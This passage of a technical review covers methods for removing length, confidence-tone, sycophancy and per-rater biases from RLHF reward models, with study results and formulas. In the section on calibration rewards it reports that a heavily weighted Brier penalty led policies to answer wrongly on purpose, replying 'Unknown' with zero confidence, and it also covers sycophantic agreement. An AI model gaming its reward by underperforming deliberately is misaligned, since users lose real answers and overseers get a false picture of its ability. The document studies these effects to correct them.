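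Like the straight line, a flexible curve still includes any real link between length and quality. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations that the right correlation between length and preference may not be exactly zero.

### Overcorrection

A request for a week's travel plan needs a longer answer than a request for the capital of Peru, so a single length penalty will be wrong for at least one of them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length. They report that their own system, which analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly, reduced unnecessary verbosity and improved answers overall.

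Fein and colleagues measured overcorrection in mathematics, where correctness does not depend on style. For each school-level problem, they collected a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. They then had a language model add explanation to the correct solution, lengthening it to about 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions by correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

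The table gives the percentage of problems on which five public reward models did so. The last two columns show the results after a correction described in the next part.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
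| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older model has the classic bias toward longer solutions. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that was much longer. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the models now prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one more often than they should. Verbosity lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 25 percentage points, to barely better than chance. Some of the loss could come from mistakes a language model introduced when it expanded the solutions, but such mistakes would not explain why the correction recovers most of the loss in three of the four models.

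But on RewardBench2, a broader benchmark covering areas such as safety and chat, all four models' rewards rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who saw only those correlations might subtract a length penalty, which would make the models underrate long correct solutions in mathematics even more.

### Removing a direction inside the model

The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal representation, a long list of numbers that its final layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that separates verbose answers from concise ones:

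p = (average representation of verbose correct answers − average representation of concise correct answers), scaled to length 1

They call p a probe. For a new answer with representation h, they remove the part that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the representation extends in the verbose direction. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected representation would be (0, 4). The final layer then computes the score as usual.

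Unlike a penalty, which always lowers the scores of long answers, the probe can correct a bias for or against length. If the final layer is linear, removing the verbose direction lowers those scores when the layer rewards that direction and raises them when the layer penalises it. The same procedure could therefore remove the older model's bias towards long solutions and most of the newer models' bias against them. The older model's accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds of solution, which shows that its earlier success with verbose ones came from their length.

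The probe also uses better information than a line fitted to scores, because both sets of answers correctly solve the same problems. The answers still differ in qualities other than correctness. The rewriting instructions asked for more explanation and a thorough account of each step, so p probably captures helpful explanation along with padding. A developer who values explanation would lose some of it by subtracting p.

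The method also assumes that one direction captures most of the model's information about length. To check this, Fein and colleagues removed one direction and tested whether a simple classifier could still distinguish long answers from short ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance for AllenAI's model. It remained well above chance for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so removing one direction leaves some length information in that model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

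Fein and colleagues compared their probe with Huang and colleagues' calibration on a task close to real training, in which a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On everyday instructions, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the team pooled all prompts. But when they measured the correlation separately for each prompt, it was 0.10 before calibration and 0.12 after. The probe reduced this per-prompt correlation to 0.04.

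A pooled curve reflects both how scores change with length among answers to one prompt and how prompts that attract long answers differ from those that attract short ones. In the mathematics test, calibration strengthened the preference of AllenAI's model for long solutions to the same problem, raising the correlation between score and length from 0.03 to 0.15. The pooled curve must have sloped downwards there, probably because harder problems have longer solutions and more wrong ones, and subtracting a downward slope adds reward for length. After calibration, the model picked a correct solution on 67.9% of problems, down from 71.5%, while with the probe it did so on 71.3%.

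Averaged over all five models, the share was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the probe, so the differences are small. With AllenAI's model on everyday instructions, the probe did worse than calibration, and both did worse than no correction. For those instructions, the team had built new probes by contrasting the longest and shortest of 64 answers, a method that no longer held correctness fixed.

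### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what a developer must have and in what determines the size of the correction.

| Method | What it needs | What determines the size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Votes and a second, smaller model | What the smaller model manages to learn |
| ODIN | Votes | Zero correlation with length in each training batch |
| R-DPO | Votes | A coefficient chosen by the developer |
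| Post-hoc calibration | Scores and lengths | The typical score at each length |
| Bias fitting | Votes and further reward model training | Zero correlation with a learned curve |
| Probe | Access to the model's internals and matched answers | The difference between long and short matched answers |

Calibration is the obvious choice for someone who can see a reward model's scores but not its internals. It is safest when the prompts are similar, because otherwise the curve may mix the effect of question difficulty with the effect of answer length. A team with several answers per prompt could avoid much of that problem by comparing lengths and scores within each prompt.

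R-DPO suits developers who train directly on votes. They can try several values of α and should compare the resulting policies at similar lengths, as the ODIN team did. For a new reward model, bias fitting handles very short answers better than ODIN, whose correlation terms measure only a straight-line relationship. Both methods are reasonable for casual conversation, where a developer may believe that length adds little, but riskier for legal or medical questions. The product of experts is now mainly of historical interest because the developer has so little control over what the bias expert learns.

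A probe is best justified when someone can produce long and short answers of equal quality. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use the same kind of information at an earlier stage. They generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity, then add them to the reward model's training data. Such pairs are easy to produce for arithmetic but much harder for essays.

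With any of these methods, a developer can subtract less than the full estimate. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying their curve by a constant adjusts the correction smoothly, and the probe has a similar setting. In the example with four answers, the full slope of 0.5 put the thorough answer second, but any coefficient from 0.06 to 0.46, such as half the slope (0.25), would have produced the right order. A developer could discover that 0.5 was too much by checking it against a few trusted comparisons between thorough and concise answers. These should include prompts that call for long answers, where overcorrection does the most damage. The developer should also watch other traits, because penalising length can make a model more overconfident.

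## Correcting the preference for confident answers

Raters tend to favour answers that sound confident over answers that admit doubt. This tendency is harder to correct than a preference for long answers, because a confident tone helps users when the answer is right and misleads them only when it is wrong.

### How tone affects people's judgement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked factual errors and were advised to look claims up online. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

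| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per instruction, so assertive answers may not have contained more errors than cautious ones, but crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in them. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

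Later work suggests that people penalize expressions of doubt more than they reward emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain, such as "The answer is", but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. In another version of the experiment, 25 new participants saw full answers and got feedback after each of 50 rounds, and the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20. Participants' scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the AI's confidence had become reliable again.

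People may rely on tone because they have little other information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged moves in a puzzle. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the accompanying message was generic, 36.4% when it contained hedges and 30.1% when they could see the board. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that human judges ignored hedges and decided by correctness. The question-answering part of that test supplied a reference answer.

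AI judges did worse on the same test. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral form but only 48% after the experimenters added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%.

### Why subtracting a constant fails

Fein and colleagues set out the order in which an unbiased reward model should rank answers if it is capable of the task:

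1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

A direct tone should therefore raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of a wrong one. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 extra point for a direct tone. The table shows what happens when a developer subtracts a constant from the score of every direct answer.

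| Answer | Original score | Subtract 0.5 | Subtract 1 | Subtract 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct, hedged | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, direct | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A small constant leaves directness profitable even in wrong answers, and a large one makes hedging profitable even in correct ones. Subtracting exactly 1 removes the bias, but then tone has no effect on the reward, and training gives the policy no reason to signal when it is unsure. The target reward needs a term that multiplies confidence by correctness:

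target reward = quality of the content + k × correctness × confidence

Here correctness is +1 or −1, and confidence is +1 for a direct answer and −1 for a hedged one. With k = 0.5, the four answers in the table would score 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which is the right order. But the developer now needs to know, or at least estimate, which answers are correct.

### Two corrections during training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, simplified the problem by asking models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 10. They found that reward models scored the same answer higher when a high number followed it, whether raters had chosen or rejected that answer. Their two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, are named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF.

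PPO-M corrects the reward model before that stage begins:

1. Take existing comparisons in which the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.
2. Add an instruction that asks for a confidence number, and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high number and one with a random low number.
3. Train the existing reward model further, so that it scores the high number above the low one for chosen answers and the low number above the high one for rejected answers.
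4. Train the policy with the corrected reward model.

The loss in step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry probability that one copy beats the other:

loss = −log P(chosen with high number beats chosen with low number) − log P(rejected with low number beats rejected with high number)

Both comparisons hold the content fixed, so the reward model can only reduce this loss by changing how it scores the confidence number.

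PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward while the policy trains. It first deletes the confidence number and scores the remaining answer, which gives r. It also keeps a running average of these scores, made up of 10% of the latest batch's mean and 90% of the previous average. The policy then receives:

reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5)

The number s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With a running average of 1, an answer with r = 2 receives 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.1. An answer with r = 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1. If the answer with r = 2 is correct and the one with r = 0 is wrong, these values follow the order that Fein and colleagues ask for.

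The formula has two weaknesses. For any given answer, the reward is linear in s, so the best stated confidence is always 0 or 1, even if the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The running average also combines scores from different prompts, but raters' comparisons only determine scores relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a good answer may fall below the average for reasons unrelated to its quality.

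Leng and colleagues tested both methods on six question sets. The table gives results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The last column gives the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

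| Training | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 76.4% | 0.58 |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 77.0% | 0.58 |

Both methods reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K (school math problems), PPO-M reduced the error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. But the last column hardly changed on CommonsenseQA, so the improvement there probably came from lower confidence overall rather than better detection of wrong answers.

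A DPO version, which adds the two PPO-M comparisons to the usual loss, had a larger effect. With Mistral-7B reasoning step by step on GSM8K, calibration error fell from 41.8 to 18.9 points and the measure of separation rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Part of the gain came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data also improved both, to 34.6 points and 0.60.

### Hedging and stated confidence in newer reward models

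Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. When the correct answer began with this hedge, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the oldest model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four recent ones.

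They then used the same kind of probe as for length to remove the direction that separates hedged from direct versions of an answer. Afterwards, every model's penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The table shows the effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, using questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer over direct wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
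| Hedged wrong answer over direct wrong one | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Direct correct answer over hedged correct one, where the model had ranked the answers correctly | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Direct correct answer over hedged correct one, where it had ranked them wrongly | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, the model almost always scored the direct version higher, whether or not it could solve the question. Afterwards, which version scored higher depended on whether the model could solve the question. Removing a constant amount could not have produced this change. The projection could because the amount it removes varies from answer to answer, and it leaves the model's other information about correctness in place. The corrected order is still not ideal, because the model scored hedged and direct wrong answers almost the same.

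The right strength of correction for stated confidence varied between models. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They calculated how strongly this label correlated with the model's own success on the question.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
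| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of the useful information from the two Llama models. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all four models. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to choose the strength.

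### Rewarding calibrated confidence directly

If a program can check every answer, the developer can replace the raters' judgement of confidence with a formula. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared many such formulas. One family subtracts a squared penalty, known as the Brier score, from a reward for correctness:

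- reward for a correct answer = 1 − k × (1 − c)²
- reward for a wrong answer = −k × c²

The stated confidence c runs from 0 to 1, and k sets the weight of the penalty. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c equals p. So if an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the formula, unlike PPO-C, gives a higher reward on average for stating 70% confidence than for claiming certainty.

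The weight k matters because the policy can always earn a reward of 0 by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of solving a problem and states this honestly. With k = 1, its expected reward is 0.09, so trying is worthwhile. With k = 2, its expected reward is −0.12, so it does better by answering wrongly on purpose. At k = 2, this is true of any problem the policy has less than a 50% chance of solving.

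Tan and colleagues observed this in training. The table shows how accurately Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered questions about a set of documents from which the team had removed two at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

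With k = 2, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward brought accuracy close to zero at every level of difficulty on one set of mathematics problems but did almost no damage on another, so a developer can't rely on a short trial to reveal the problem. With k = 1, the policy has no incentive to fail on purpose. Training on correctness alone doesn't create that incentive either, but it left the models the most overconfident.

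These formulas assume each answer is either completely right or completely wrong. Tan and colleagues also warn that mistakes by the program that grades answers can distort the confidence the policy learns.

### When nobody can check the answer

PPO-M and PPO-C can be used on tasks that have no answer key, such as an essay on the causes of a war, because they treat a rater's choice or a high reward as a sign that an answer deserves confidence. But if raters chose a wrong answer for its assertive tone, PPO-M will train the reward model to reward high confidence in that answer. PPO-C removes the confidence number but leaves the assertive prose around it. Crowdworkers missed many errors in assertive answers, which suggests that this risk is serious.

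A developer could instead build a correction from questions with known answers and apply it to other prompts. Fein and colleagues tested their hedging probe on a broader benchmark, where it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale), and average accuracy stayed at 70.1%. The change in tone therefore carried over to new material, but these ratings do not measure whether the answers expressed doubt in the right places.

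Developers can also match a model's wording to its uncertainty, which they can estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found only a weak correlation between how assertive people thought a model's text was and how certain the model was internally. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning improved the calibration of hedges.

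A model can be certain and wrong. In the puzzle study, hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty lowered people's acceptance of wrong moves only to 50.2%, while the other hedges lowered it to 36.4%. The uncertainty-based hedges also did not help people tell right moves from wrong ones as much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of the answers that models hedged without prompting were wrong, but so were 40.2% of the unhedged ones, and three quarters of all wrong answers carried no hedge. Rewarding models for hedging more often would not by itself make them hedge the answers that are wrong.

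Giving raters better evidence may be more effective. People accepted the fewest wrong moves when they could see the board, and human judges with a reference answer did not penalise hedging. Developers could supply sources with factual answers or test results with code, and spend more on experts where neither exists. Raters who can check the content have less reason to judge it by its tone, which leaves less bias to subtract afterwards.

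### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy raises a similar problem, because agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is 12" to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help. Ideally, a model would always favour agreement with a correct suggestion and never with a wrong one.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
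|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

One attempted correction removed a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, this lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But correct suggestions also helped less often. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, they led it to the right answer 57.0% of the time before the correction and 16.8% afterwards. For AllenAI's model on school mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while the benefit from correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

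The probe worked better for hedging than for agreement with the user because a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" is separate from the answer. A reward model that ignores the phrase can still use its information about the question. But a user's suggestion may be the best information available when the model cannot determine the answer, and removing the influence of agreement removes that information too.

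The models' internal representations fit this explanation. A simple classifier distinguished hedged from direct answers well in all five models, scoring between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only between 0.49 and 0.77 when distinguishing agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one. Removing a single direction therefore tends to suppress both kinds of agreement.

Some loss of helpful agreement may be acceptable. A reward model that cannot solve a problem cannot reliably tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one, so the value of deferring to users depends on how often they are right. Users are usually right about their own circumstances but less often right about drug interactions. A developer with an answer key could train on both correct and wrong suggestions and reward agreement only with the correct ones, much as PPO-M rewards high confidence only in chosen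 answers. Without an answer key, the developer would again depend on raters, who may share the user's mistake.

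## Estimating each rater's own bias

When a dataset records who cast each vote, a modeller can compare how different raters judged the same answers and estimate each rater's bias. These estimates can show that one rater favours long answers more than another does. But when all the raters share a preference, the estimates can't show how much of it is bias.

### Four ways in which raters differ

Suppose again that a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5. The table shows how five raters might perceive the two answers.

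| Rater | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.5 | 0 |
| Severe (subtracts 2 from every answer) | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Uses a wide scale (doubles every score) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unreliable (registers a fifth of the difference) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drawn to length (adds 1.0 to long answers) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Only the rater who favours length ranks the long answer first. Severity cancels out when one person compares two answers, and a wider scale changes the gap between the scores but not their order. The unreliable rater chooses the short answer only 52% of the time, so this person's votes still favour the right answer on average, but a modeller needs more of them to detect the preference.

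Severity does matter when different people score different answers. If a strict rater gives a good answer 60 out of 100 and a lenient rater gives a worse one 70, the raw scores put the two answers in the wrong order. The many-facet Rasch model, widely used for assessments that depend on raters, adjusts for this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to five-point ratings of summaries:

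log-odds of the next higher rating = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the same family of models, called item response theory, to correct human ratings of AI systems.

For comparisons, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each rater's reliability together with the rewards:

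log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = reliability × (reward of A − reward of B)

A rater with a reliability of 1 is ideal, one with 0 clicks at random, and one with −1 consistently votes backwards. The method needs no questions with known answers, and in the team's experiments it worked well even with many random and hostile voters. But votes determine only the product of reliability and reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving all the reliabilities changes no prediction, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by standardising the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability changes no prediction either, so the modeller has to assume that most people aren't voting backwards.

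Estimating reliability does not remove a shared bias and can reinforce it. If most raters favour length, the fitted rewards will favour length too. A rater who ignores length will disagree with the fitted rewards and look unreliable, so the model will give that person's votes less weight. To avoid this, the model needs a separate term for length.

### A bias coefficient for each rater

In 2024, Ferrara and other colleagues published a ranking model called Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons (BARP), which adds such a term. Each item has one quality score, and each rater has their own bias coefficient for items from a declared group. Ferrara and colleagues built this model into DPO and called the result Bias-Adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO. For rater k:

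log-odds that k prefers A to B = β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B) + θₖ × (attribute of A − attribute of B)

The log-ratios are the same as in R-DPO, and θₖ is the rater's bias coefficient. The attribute is 1 if the answer has the declared feature and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy and the coefficients together to reduce the usual loss, whereas R-DPO uses one hand-picked coefficient for all raters. Setting every θₖ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

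As in R-DPO, the bias term changes how much the policy learns from each vote. Training weights a vote by the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, so a surprising vote counts for more. At the start of training, when ordinary DPO weights every vote at 0.5, the weights for two raters with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 would be:

| Vote | Rater with θ = 0.5 | Rater with θ = 1.5 |
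|---|---|---|
| For the answer with the attribute | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| For the answer without it | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Both answers have it, or neither does | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A vote that goes with the rater's bias counts for less, and a vote against it counts for more.

### What the identities add

Suppose that these two people judge many pairs of identical answers, one signed "Emily Miller" and the other "Greg Miller". The first rater prefers "Emily" with log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time, and the second with log-odds of 1.5, or 82% of the time. The text is the same, so their votes depend only on what the name is worth in the target reward and on their own biases. Every row of this table fits the votes:

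| Value of "Emily" in the target reward | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second rater's coefficient is always 1.0 higher than the first's, but their average could be anything. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any number of raters, the votes determine each rater's bias relative to the others but not the average bias, just as pooled votes do not determine a single coefficient. The top row is the natural choice for a name, but it fits the votes no better than the other rows.

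The theorem applies to raters who are connected. Two raters are connected if they judged the same pair and only one answer in it had the attribute, or if a chain of such connections through other raters links them. Otherwise, a difference in their votes might come from the answers they saw. For example, the second rater could have judged pairs in which "Emily" had signed the better answer. Assigning raters to pairs at random normally creates enough overlap. A rater who always chooses the answer with the attribute is a separate problem, because the fit keeps improving however large that rater's coefficient gets.

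### Two ways to set the average

By default, BA-DPO anchors the average to the reference policy. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy and all coefficients at zero. The policy, the coefficients or both could then change to fit the raters' shared preference. In practice, the coefficients account for most of that fit because Ferrara and colleagues train them at a much higher learning rate, 0.01 compared with 0.0000005 for the smaller of their two main models. The policy therefore keeps roughly the reference policy's rate of the attribute, including any existing imbalance.

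The loss does not guarantee this outcome. In a check on the smaller model, the team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole policy. BA-DPO removed 93% and 84% of the shifts DPO had produced towards two kinds of name. When the policy's learning rate was four times as high, it removed only 72% and 55%, although the learned coefficient for one of the attributes was almost the same. The policy had absorbed part of the bias before the coefficient could grow. These were single runs, but they suggest that developers should not assume the default anchor will work with new training settings.

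The other option is to choose a target rate. To move an attribute from rate p to rate t, the developer changes its value in the policy's reward by:

c = β × (log-odds of t − log-odds of p)

After ordinary DPO, for example, the larger model gave women's names a probability of 96.7%, or 3.38 in log-odds. An even split is 0 in log-odds, so reaching it with β = 0.1 requires a change of −0.34. Adding 0.34 to every rater's coefficient offsets this change, so the fit to the votes stays the same.

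Ferrara and colleagues tried this on smaller models that DPO had already biased. They had each model answer new prompts, made copies of its answers with different names, and trained it on those pairs with a fixed offset and no new votes. The calculated offset lowered the probability of a woman's name only from 96% to 74%, so they calibrated the offset on one model. With the calibrated offset, the probabilities averaged across three models were 50% for women's names and 47% for names associated with Black people.

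However, equal probabilities did not produce equal numbers of signatures. In one balanced model's output, 69% of the signatures were still names of Black women. Many of the listed names associated with Black people begin with the same few tokens, while those associated with white people are mostly distinct single tokens. The text-generation method discards unlikely tokens, so it removed many of the white names before choosing one. A developer who wants balanced output has to measure the output as well as the probabilities.

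### The experiment with planted biases

The main test used the signed answers described earlier, with 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. All three groups favoured women's names. Two groups also favoured names associated with Black people, and the third slightly disfavoured them. The team trained Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to compare BA-DPO with two methods designed for disagreement between raters. Group-DRO gives more weight to the groups the policy currently fits worst. EM-DPO sorts raters into types, trains a policy for each type and mixes the policies.

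The table shows the probability of each kind of name.

| Training | Woman's name, Qwen | Black-associated name, Qwen | Woman's name, Llama | Black-associated name, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one shared coefficient | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| BA-DPO, individual coefficients | 54.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |
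| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| EM-DPO | 92.3% | 70.2% | – | – |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift DPO caused. With the signatures deleted, a reward model scored the answers about as highly as before. Group-DRO helped little because the raters mostly agreed, and reweighting raters who share a bias does not remove it. EM-DPO put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into a single type, so it failed to separate the three groups. It lowered the rate of Black-associated names only by mixing in a policy with the opposite bias.

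These conditions favour BA-DPO because the simulated raters voted according to the additive model it assumes, but both attributes still had to be declared. When the team declared only gender, BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift towards women's names and almost none of the shift towards Black-associated names. Most of the gender bias remained because DPO still favoured the names of Black women.

The result for Black-associated names on the smaller model was weaker partly because strong biases have a limited effect on votes. The three groups had average biases of 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11, with a mean of 1.13. Raters with exactly these biases would choose the Black-associated name 93%, 42% and 75% of the time, or 70% overall, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.85. In the actual votes, where raters within each group also varied, the log-odds were 0.70. The shared coefficient settled between 0.62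 and 0.68, below the mean bias of 1.13, so some of the bias remained in the policy.

### Length bias among 227 real raters

To test with real people, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 answer pairs, each judged by four of 227 raters. Removing ties left 30,847 votes. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won 73% of the votes. The table gives the results for the smaller model, including those for SamPO, another DPO variant designed to reduce length bias.

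| Training | Average length in tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Prediction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 12.6 |
| BA-DPO, one shared coefficient | 341 | 45% | 1.9 |
| BA-DPO, individual coefficients | 335 | 51% | 0.1 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −4.0 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 8.8 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | −6% | 12.2 |

The gap in the last column is how much better the policy's implied reward predicts new votes when the two answers differ clearly in length than when they don't. BA-DPO almost closed the gap, while R-DPO reversed it and made the policy favour shorter answers on pairs with a clear length difference. On the larger model, BA-DPO removed 46–50% of the added length and reduced the gap from 9.5 points to between 3 and 5.

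BA-DPO probably left half of the added length in place because its coefficient settled at about 0.8. The raw votes would give a coefficient of 0.99 if every win for a longer answer were due to bias. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the raters' real bias, or whether the remaining length was useful. Ferrara and colleagues rely on the prediction gap because length has no natural target.

But a gap near zero does not by itself show that BA-DPO removed only bias. In an earlier set of runs on the same data, DPO's implied reward predicted 64.0% of votes when the answers clearly differed in length and 52.1% when they did not. After BA-DPO with one coefficient, these figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. The small model had predicted votes mainly from length, and the correction removed most of its ability to do so. The same result would appear if longer answers had often been better and BA-DPO had removed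 the preference for better answers along with the bias.

Formatting gave a similar result. Answers with Markdown, a simple markup for headings and bold text, won about as often as longer answers did, but DPO barely increased the use of Markdown. DPO still produced a prediction gap of 6.6 points, which BA-DPO reduced to 0.4 or less. R-DPO has no setting for formatting. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% after DPO. The team therefore used a weaker version in the main tests.

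### Why one coefficient was enough

Individual coefficients hardly changed the policy in either experiment, because a policy receives the prompt but not the rater's identity. For the two people who preferred "Emily" by 0.5 and 1.5, a policy can learn the average preference of 1.0, but it can't adjust that preference for each person. One shared coefficient is enough to absorb the average.

The individual estimates are useful for understanding the raters. In the planted experiment, their correlation with the true biases was 0.95 for women's names and 0.98 for Black-associated names. On pairs that differed in the second attribute, the smaller model correctly predicted 75.2% of new votes with the individual estimates, the same as with the true biases, and 64.9% with a shared coefficient. For the group that leaned the other way, it predicted 69% with the individual estimates and 50% with the shared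 coefficient.

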